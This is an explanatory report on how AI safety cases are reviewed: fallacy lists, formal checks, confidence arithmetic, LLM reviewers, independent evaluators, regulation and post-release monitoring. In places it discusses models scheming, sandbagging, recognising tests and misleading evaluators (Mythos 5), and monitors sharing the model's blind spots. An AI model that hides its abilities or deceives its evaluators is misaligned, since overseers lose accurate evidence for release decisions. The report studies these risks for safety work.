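| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon confuses the obstacle detector | The model makes a new kind of attack possible |

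Greenwell and colleagues' fallacies make up most of the list's first category, but the list also covers problems that a reviewer looking only for bad reasoning would have no reason to ask about, such as a stolen model.

Applying the labels still takes judgement. The taxonomy gives "the drone is safe because its last 100 flights had no issues" as an example of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that past random events affect future ones. But if those flights resembled the next one, they are evidence of safety. By the 3/*p* rule, they show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of flights have a problem. The statement claims too much because 100 flights can't rule out a lower rate of problems, not because it commits the gambler's fallacy.

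The researchers applied the taxonomy to a new safety case they wrote for a system that authorises drone flights. They leave trials with other users to future work, and they warn that reviewers who keep to fixed categories may become less inventive about new dangers. This drawback is serious for AI because a list drawn from drones and similar machines is likely to be incomplete.

Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist for cyber inability arguments. Its questions cover both the argument and its authors, including whether they looked for evidence against their claim and whether similar test methods have underestimated a model before. These questions target known weaknesses of AI testing, but nobody has shown that developers who answer them write better safety cases.

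### What logic can check

Some errors don't depend on the subject matter, and a computer can find them. The author translates the argument into symbols, and a program checks whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

Suppose the developer in the cyber example argues that the model fails the test tasks and therefore doesn't raise the risk of a serious attack. The program reports a gap because nothing in the argument connects the tasks to real attacks. The developer adds the premise that the tasks represent every route to such an attack, and the argument now passes, whether or not the premise is true. The program can also detect circular reasoning, such as an argument whose conclusion is among its premises.

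Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* shows how a false conclusion can pass such a check. Given that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, the program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees at once that "bank" has changed meaning, but such a change can be harder to spot in a safety case. For example, one item on Barrett and colleagues' checklist concerns the word "uplift", meaning the extra help that a model gives an attacker. The word might have a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than in the claims below.

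Making an argument logically valid can also move the doubt from the inference to a premise. Graydon gives the common argument that engineers searched adequately for hazards and controlled all those they found, so every hazard is under control. An accident from a hazard they missed would refute that conclusion. Changing the first premise to "engineers have found all the hazards" makes the conclusion follow with certainty, but nobody can be certain that the new premise is true.

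In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues try to extend automatic checking to errors like these. They built a small formal vocabulary from the Eurocontrol airspace study, one of the three cases in which Greenwell and colleagues had found fallacies. If an argument says that a system is safe because each part is safe, their method looks for a statement that the parts don't interact. This might have drawn attention to the study's missing handovers between regions. But an author could pass this check by adding the statement, whether or not it was true, so the method is more useful for prompting reviewers to ask whether the parts interact than for establishing whether they do.

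Graydon surveyed 20 papers, none later than 2014, that proposed formalising safety arguments or similar arguments. Six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion, but none had substantial evidence for this. None showed that the errors a machine can catch are common in real safety cases. Only Rushby, who hoped that machine checking would free expert reviewers for harder questions, said plainly that the benefit was a hypothesis.

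The limited evidence suggests that formal errors are rare in safety cases. According to Graydon, the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues counted were of seven kinds, none of them strictly formal. Greenwell and colleagues may not have recorded every formal error, because their list of fallacies left out errors of deduction. The list did include circular reasoning, but they counted no examples of it.

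Managers and mechanical engineers may also be unable to read formal notation. If they misunderstand the argument as a result, formalising it could cause more errors than it removes. Graydon proposes inexpensive experiments that would settle much of this. One group of volunteers would look for every kind of fallacy and another only for those a machine can't find. The researchers would compare the groups' times and count the formal errors that people missed.

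Assurance 2.0 provides part of the benefit without special software. Its guidance is to use only two simple rules of inference: combining several claims into one, and concluding B from A and "if A, then B". Authors who follow this guidance will seldom make logical mistakes for a program to find, so most of the risk is then in the premises.

### Putting numbers on confidence

Assurance 2.0 weighs each piece of evidence by how much it changes confidence, because a high final figure may only reflect a high starting one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is already 90% sure that its model can't carry out cyberattacks. A model without the ability always fails the tests. If a capable model would also fail half the time because of weak elicitation, a failure raises the developer's confidence to:

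0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.947

Confidence rises to 98.9% if better elicitation cuts a capable model's chance of failing to one in ten, but stays at 90% if a capable model would always fail on purpose, because the test then provides no evidence. All three developers can report that they are at least 90% confident and that the model failed every task. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how large a change in confidence is enough. The size needed presumably depends on what could go wrong.

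The next step is to combine the claims, and Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to do this. The product method multiplies the probabilities, as if the claims were independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one.

| Confidence in the three subclaims | Product | One minus the sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.857 | 0.85 |
| 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.432 | 0.3 |
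| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.216 | 0 (the sum is −0.2) |

The sum of doubts doesn't assume that the claims are independent, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. The chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the claims are related, and the two are equal when no two claims can be false together. The method therefore gives a safe lower limit on the chance that all the claims are true, even when the same team and budget lie behind every claim.

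The limit is often too low to be useful. In the seven-part monitoring example, where the product method gave 20%, the sum of doubts gave a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to zero. A careful safety case with 100 claims, each 99% certain, would also get zero, compared with 37% by the product method. Bloomfield and Rushby let authors raise a result by hand to reflect extra care. This is sensible, but a developer could keep raising the result until it is high enough.

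More elaborate methods include Bayesian networks, which allow claims to depend on each other and to matter to different degrees, and Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates disbelief in a claim from a lack of evidence about it. Both require people to supply more inputs than simpler methods do.

Barrett and colleagues report that NASA's Graydon and Holloway examined methods of this kind and found that they can give implausible results. The people who propose these methods usually show one example in which the answer looks reasonable, instead of running an experiment or checking past cases. A method could mislead by averaging the confidence in the three subclaims. Confidences of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 would average 0.67, although the whole argument fails if the third claim is false.

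Bloomfield and Rushby expect their own method to escape this criticism because they apply it only to arguments that have already passed a check for soundness, and because it is conservative. These precautions protect against the averaging mistake but not against bad inputs. They also say the absolute values mean little and people should use them only for comparison. Practitioners are more sceptical. Of 19 interviewed about how they gain confidence in safety cases, 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

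Confidence estimates are modestly useful for comparing possible improvements to a safety case. If three claims have confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, raising the weakest to 0.8 increases the product from 0.43 to 0.58, while making the 0.9 claim certain increases it only to 0.48. A developer could probably have guessed that it should work on the weakest claim first, but the best choice is less obvious in an argument with hundreds of claims.

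### Expert estimates from a language model

Barrett and colleagues suggest estimating the inputs with a version of the Delphi method, which SaferAI also used for its cyberattack models. They replaced the human panel with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each a role such as economist or technology futurist. The copies estimated probabilities over up to five rounds. Copies whose answers changed little counted for more in the final figure.

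They tested this on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning they matched more closely how often the events happened. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen. If 35 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered "35%" every time would be perfectly calibrated. This limitation may apply to the panel, which gave less extreme answers than the human forecasters.

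Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the cyber template were to hold. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73%. The estimate was 73% for the defeater about hostile states having better training data, and 66% for the one about evaluators choosing biased tasks under pressure. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count in the method's favour, but copies of one model can give the same wrong answer every time.

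They would decide which defeater to investigate first from such estimates, the effort each would take, and its effect on the rest of the argument. The estimates hardly help to rank seven of the defeaters, because the differences among them are not much larger than the variation between runs. The eighth, that models scheme and so escape the effects of further training, stands out because the panel gave it only a 19% chance, which would have put it near the bottom of the list. The low estimate may have been reasonable for the models of the time, but by August 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Mythos 5 had misled its evaluators.

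Barrett and colleagues present all this as a first experiment, and they think a mixed panel of people and models would do better. They also say that the process of estimating confidence can improve a safety case, even though credible numbers are hard to get. Apostolakis defends risk assessment with a similar argument, and neither argument has been tested.

### Language models as reviewers

Developers could also ask a language model to write the safety case or find its flaws. Adelard's report for Britain's nuclear regulator lists writing safety cases as a possible use of such models. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes an early attempt to generate defeaters automatically for eliminative argumentation.

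*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study by Graydon and Lehman (2025), looked for scientific evidence behind such proposals. It found 14 works, eight of which described a test of the idea. Some researchers had asked a model questions about safety-case notations, such as how many kinds of element a diagram contains. The answers are in manuals on the internet, and knowing them doesn't show that a model can judge an argument.

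The more informative tests checked whether a model could reproduce defeaters that people had already found. In one, researchers gave a model 58 statements from an engineering argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Human assessors judged that the model "completely identified more than half of all defeaters". Graydon and Lehman think results like this prove little. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model may have been repeating what it had read. The examples were also small academic exercises, far simpler than the safety case for a real aircraft.

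Graydon and Lehman give no false-alarm rate for this test. One would be hard to measure, because when a model raises a doubt that isn't on the human list, either the model may be wrong or the people may have missed a flaw. But the rate matters a great deal. Suppose a safety case has 100 claims and 10 of them are flawed. A model that detects 60% of the flaws and wrongly flags 20% of the sound claims would flag 24 claims, 6 of them flawed. Reviewers would have to investigate all 24, and four flaws would remain undetected.

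The nearest real figures come from a different task, auditing benchmarks. In Wang and colleagues' audit, people fully confirmed 73% of the AI agent's reports that they checked, and the agent missed a third of the known faults in one benchmark. AI could well do worse on safety arguments, because it is easier to settle whether an answer key is wrong than whether a list of dangers is complete. However, most of the studies that NASA reviewed used models that are now old, and current ones would probably find more flaws.

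Graydon and Lehman doubt that better models would remove the main difficulty of a safety case, which they argue is the thinking. They add that automation may tempt people to think less. Checking a model's output is a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people check. As a warning, they show Google's AI summary for a search about safety cases for "PES", by which they presumably meant programmable electronic systems. The summary went on to recommend masks and gloves. Bloomfield (2025) raises a related worry in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, which distinguishes people who produce good safety cases despite struggling from those who produce them because they struggle.

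These objections are stronger against a model that writes the safety case than against one that criticises it after people have finished their own search for flaws. But Graydon and Lehman point out that if models have only absorbed common patterns of defeaters, reviewers might do as well with a checklist. A fair trial would give the same argument to three groups of reviewers, one unaided, one with a checklist and one with a model, and count the real problems each group found per hour.

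### If the reviewer has the same weaknesses

AI developers would often be asking a language model to review a safety case for a language model, perhaps for itself. Suppose human reviewers miss 40% of the flaws in a safety case, and so does the model. If their misses are independent, 16% of the flaws escape both, but if they miss the same flaws, 40% do, and the model finds nothing that the humans missed. The overlap is likely to be even larger when a model checks tests that another copy of it helped to design. If the model can't generate a certain kind of attack, the first copy will leave it off the list of attacks to test and the second will fail to detect the omission.

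Sandbagging makes the problem worse, because if the model under review hides what it can do, a copy acting as reviewer may hide the evidence. Using another company's model as the reviewer would help with deliberate concealment, but less with honest mistakes, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

A model's criticism is still useful, because people can check any flaw it points out, whatever the model's motives or weaknesses. They can't do the same for flaws it doesn't mention. A developer can therefore safely use a model to add defeaters to a list, but shouldn't count a review that finds no flaws as evidence that no defeaters remain. The same applies to Claude's review in Anthropic's August risk report.

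Developers could learn more by planting flaws in a safety case and seeing how many the model finds. If it found 12 of 20, its detection rate for flaws of that kind would be between about 36% and 81%, with 95% confidence. However, planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, and a model that recognises the test could deliberately perform better on it than in a real review.

The evidence is strongest for the search for defeaters, and even that comes from individual cases without a comparison group.

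| Type of error | Method | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step or circular reasoning | Formal checking | Reliable for what it checks, but nobody has shown that these errors are common |
| Irrelevant evidence or ambiguous wording | Reviewers with a list of fallacies | Weak: two reviewers found mostly different errors |
| False premise or misleading evidence | Search for defeaters | Moderate: it uncovered real problems at QNX and elsewhere, without a comparison group |
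| Overlooked danger | Taxonomy or checklist of defeaters | Very weak: no trials with independent users |
| Flawed risk calculation | Rae and colleagues' maturity model | Weak: it matches published reviews, but nobody has tested whether it improves them |
| Many small doubts that add up | Confidence calculations | Sound arithmetic, unreliable inputs; useful at most for comparison |
| Flaws that human reviewers miss | Language model as reviewer | Very weak: one test found over half of the known defeaters, with no false-alarm rate |

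## Independent arguments, outside review and monitoring after release

Even a careful search for defeaters can miss a flaw, so a developer shouldn't rely on one argument when deciding whether to release a system. It can add a second argument that doesn't depend on the first, let outsiders examine its reasoning, and watch after release for signs that a premise was false. Nuclear operators do all of this. AI developers will gain less from copying them if the second argument, the outsiders and the monitoring repeat the original argument's mistakes.

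### Two arguments for the same claim

An argument leg is one of two or more separate lines of argument for the same claim. A developer might argue that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and also that its safeguards would stop the attack if it could. Suppose each leg has a 0.1 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both legs are flawed is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If each leg is flawed with probability *p*, and the correlation between the flaws is *r*, the chance is:

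P(both flawed) = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two arguments each have a 0.1 chance of being flawed and their flaws have a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.037, nearly four times the 0.01 expected if the flaws were independent. Improving each argument doesn't solve the problem. If each has only a 0.01 chance of being flawed, the same correlation makes a double failure about 31 times as likely as it would be with independent flaws.

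In the earlier cyber example, the argument had a 0.143 chance of being unsound and the overall risk was 0.0015. A second leg of the same quality would reduce that risk to 0.0003 if its flaws were independent of the first leg's, but only to about 0.0007 if the correlation were 0.3. Even then, the second leg would be worth the extra work. But nobody knows the correlation for a real safety case, because measuring it would require many pairs of arguments whose flaws were all known.

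Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much a second argument, or "leg", adds in a simplified case. The claim is that a plant's safety software fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. One leg is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure. It depends on the "oracle", which decides whether the software responded correctly in each test. The other leg is a proof that the software meets its specification, which gives little assurance if the specification is wrong. An engineer who misunderstands what the software should do could get both the specification and the oracle wrong, so the two mistakes tend to occur together.

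This table shows the remaining doubt, which is the probability that the claim is false even though the tests and the proof both succeeded. The last column multiplies the doubt left by each leg alone, as if the legs were independent.

| Expert's initial confidence | Proof alone | Tests alone | Both legs | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in the specification, 80% in the oracle | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
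| 60% in each | 18% | 14% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 40% in each | 23% | 20% | 19% | 4.6% |
| 65% in the specification, 50% in the oracle | 12% | 12% | 4.5% | 1.4% |

In the first three rows, adding the proof to the tests barely helps. In the last row, the proof removes almost two-thirds of the doubt, and Littlewood and Wright offer this as a case where it helps considerably. But the expert in that row oddly believes that the oracle is more likely to be right if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright describe the relationship as positive, with a covariance of 0.075, but the probabilities they list give −0.075. With a covariance of +0.075, their formula leaves about 9% doubt after both the tests and the proof, so the proof would remove only about a quarter of the doubt.

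A second leg can even lower confidence. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the expert starts out 80% confident in the claim. About 10,000 clean tests alone raise this to 99.96%, and a successful proof alone raises it to 96.6%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. The expert had thought that the software almost certainly contained some fault, so a proof that it has none suggests that the specification is wrong. In that case the oracle is probably wrong too, and the clean tests mean much less. They admit that some of these beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would run into the problem.

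If a model behaves perfectly in every test of its goals, AI developers may reasonably suspect that it recognises the tests. That suspicion also gives them less reason to trust their tests of what the model can do.

The usual arguments in AI safety cases overlap. Inability and trustworthiness arguments both rely on tests that the model may recognise as tests. Control arguments rely on monitors, which are often AI models with similar training and similar blind spots. The same staff often choose the tests for every argument and work towards the same launch date. For these reasons, a correlation of 0.3 could easily be too low an estimate.

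A second leg is more promising if it uses a different kind of argument. Some older safety cases pair a complicated argument with a deliberately simple one. For narrow uses of AI, the simple argument could rest on a guard such as a fixed payment limit, which works whether or not the model has deceived its testers.

### How Britain's nuclear regulator reviews a safety case

People outside the company can also review the argument. At a British nuclear site, people who didn't write the safety case must check it before it goes to the regulator, ONR. ONR's specialist inspectors then examine a sample of it, focusing on the parts where a mistake would matter most. They can enter the site, demand documents and question staff. The operator needs ONR's permission for major steps, such as starting up a new reactor, and ONR can order a plant to shut down.

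Sampling limits what inspectors can find. If a safety case has one fatal flaw and inspectors closely read a fifth of the case, chosen at random, they have an 80% chance of not reading the flawed part. Experienced inspectors do better because they know where flaws usually are, but that knowledge is least useful for a new technology.

Nobody seems to have measured how many errors ONR's reviews catch or miss. Evidence from elsewhere shows only that outside reviewers find some errors. Reviewers found flaws in Google DeepMind's safety case, and METR's reviews have led Anthropic to revise its risk reports, but nobody knows how many flaws these reviews missed. A regulator's legal powers don't help if it hands the work back to the company, as the FAA did when it delegated its review of the 737 MAX's software to Boeing.

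### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction.

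Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review. Anthropic says it may extend SecureBio's rights later.

These terms took some negotiation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions.

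Redactions can still make a report hard to check. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details would have helped competitors go faster. Even if that is true, the public has to trust METR instead of checking its reasoning.

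According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower, although its chief executive had also promised employee-like access. Besides Apollo Research, whose four claims concern whether models subvert safeguards, OpenAI chose three organisations:

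- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved and can't read the company's internal messages, according to a critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to others and it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

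Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is a serious gap, because the Nimrod, Fukushima and 737 MAX assessments all failed partly because of how organisations behaved. A reviewer who studies only the model would not notice that somebody had ignored a warning. By contrast, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outsiders to assess companies' safety and security practices.

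Even so, access during training is an improvement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

### Capacity and money

A few outside reviewers can't read everything that thousands of AI agents write. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI, over three visits, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, and one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't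 look independent at all* (2026).

METR and Redwood told Reuters that they stood by their findings and that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. Such concerns can soften a report even when the company has no veto over it.

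Payment raises a similar problem. Anthropic is directly funding the work of Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. In September, more than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture doesn't meet that condition, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes.

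METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

A reviewer can be independent of the companies that fund it. British nuclear operators pay for most of ONR's work, but they can't pick another regulator or stop paying because they dislike a finding. A compulsory levy on AI companies would work the same way if someone other than the companies assigned the evaluators. Anthropic itself says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

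Pooled funding would not make the reviewers more varied. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could affect reviews of both companies' models. Anthropic separates the METR team working on its premises from METR's other staff, which protects Anthropic's secrets but also prevents the two groups from spotting each other's mistakes.

### Testing each other's models

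Competitors have different staff and tests, and a strong incentive to look for faults in each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, especially around misuse, and that OpenAI found Anthropic's models weaker at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards.

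In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that the companies had discussed a legally binding agreement to repeat the exercise. The report relied on a single source, and it was unclear whether the companies had finalised anything, according to 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*. In late November, a completed agreement had still shown no public sign of existing. The proposal covers only models already on sale, so it couldn't prevent a bad release or reveal what a model does inside its developer's own systems. The companies might also test each other too leniently, because each depends on the other's goodwill.

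### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest arrangement to a legal duty to write a safety case. A company that signs it must give the Commission a report on each model with serious risks, explaining why the risks are acceptable and stating the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. With some exceptions, the company must also use independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies under it and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Unlike ONR, the Commission doesn't have to give permission before a company releases a model.

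California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose what they do and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the law a critical first step but says California still needs to strengthen independent assessment and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. California's two new audit bills address part of this. Illinois will require audits from 2028, by which time developers will probably have replaced today's models several times.

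Leading AI companies committed to independent evaluation in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, but Reuters notes that the accord doesn't specify how to carry out the reviews. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord as a reason for its agreements with the four assessors, so the accord has had some effect.

| Arrangement | State in late 2026 | What an outsider can do |
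|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Running since October | Publish findings, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreements signed in November | Investigate and publish within an agreed scope |
| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-testing | Under discussion; no confirmed agreement | Test models already on sale |
| EU code and AI Act | In force | Fine a company or make it withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Receive disclosures and incident reports; sue |
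| Illinois's audits | Begin in 2028 | Nothing yet |
| White House accord | Signed in September; voluntary | Nothing enforceable |

None of these gives an outsider a power like ONR's to read the safety argument and refuse permission before a model is released. The evaluators with the best access can only publish their findings, while the authorities with legal powers have much less access.

### Updating the safety case

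A safety case can also become wrong after a sound review, because the model, its users or its attackers change. Engineers use the term "dynamic safety case" for one that they keep revising as evidence arrives. Makers of self-driving cars have developed the idea furthest. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the standard UL 4600 requires them to track safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer be true.

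Cârlan and colleagues adapted this approach to AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They proposed a system that links indicators to claims and partly automates the revision of the safety case, and demonstrated it on a safety case about cyberattacks. Lee and colleagues have since set out a similar pattern for AI systems that change often, in which the developer compares each new version with the last, dates its evidence, sets alert thresholds, and keeps a way to return to the earlier version. Buhl and colleagues also recommend tracking indicators for the claims in a safety case.

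Suppose a developer's safety case relies on its monitor missing at most 5% of attempted cyberattacks. Every week, the developer's staff secretly send 100 realistic attacks through the live system and count the misses. They have agreed to raise an alarm if the monitor misses 10 or more.

| True share of attacks missed | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 94% |

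If the premise is true and the monitor misses exactly 5%, a false alarm happens about once every 35 weeks. If attackers find a trick that doubles the share missed, the alarm goes off after about two weeks on average. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, which may lead staff to start ignoring alarms.

The developer should treat an alarm as an unresolved defeater and respond according to a rule it wrote before release. For example, it could switch off the model's advanced cyber features the same day, and withdraw the model if nobody restores the monitor's performance within a week. Without such a rule, managers would have to make an expensive decision under commercial pressure. Tepco's managers faced a similar decision when new evidence undermined their tsunami estimate, and they chose further study.

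This indicator works because it tests a premise directly, without waiting for a successful attack. But it depends on the planted attacks resembling real ones. If attackers invent a method the staff haven't thought of, the weekly count will stay low while the monitor misses real attacks. Indicators also can't test a premise that nobody wrote down.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody chose to measure. In September, OpenAI proposed common international standards for classifying, tracking and reporting AI safety incidents, but said these should not automatically become conditions for a licence (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). Standards would help because raw counts are hard to interpret. California's attorney general cited 80 incidents when the state sued OpenAI in November. A company that reports 80 incidents may be more dangerous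 than one that reports ten, or it may search for them more thoroughly. A regulator that punished every report would encourage companies to search less.

### Harms that can't be undone

Monitoring helps most with harm that happens repeatedly. Suppose a model would contribute to an average of five serious frauds a year. If the developer detects the first and withdraws the model, it prevents most of the rest. Suppose instead that the model has a 20% chance of helping someone cause a deadly epidemic within a year. A plan to withdraw the model after the epidemic starts doesn't lower that chance, and the developer would have a perfect safety record until then.

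Monitoring can reduce the chance of such a disaster only if warning signs come first. Suppose that for every successful attack there are on average 20 failed attempts of the same kind, in random order. The chance that the successful one comes first is 1 in 21, or about 5%. A developer that closed off that route after the first failed attempt would therefore prevent most of these disasters. But it would have to notice an attempt that did no damage, understand what it meant, and act before the next one. A careful attacker might also practise on a copy of a model that no developer can monitor.

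An alarm that somebody has stolen the model also comes too late. Protection against harms like these has to be in place before the developer trains or releases the model, so the developer needs strong evidence for its safety case and barriers that hold even if the safety case is wrong.
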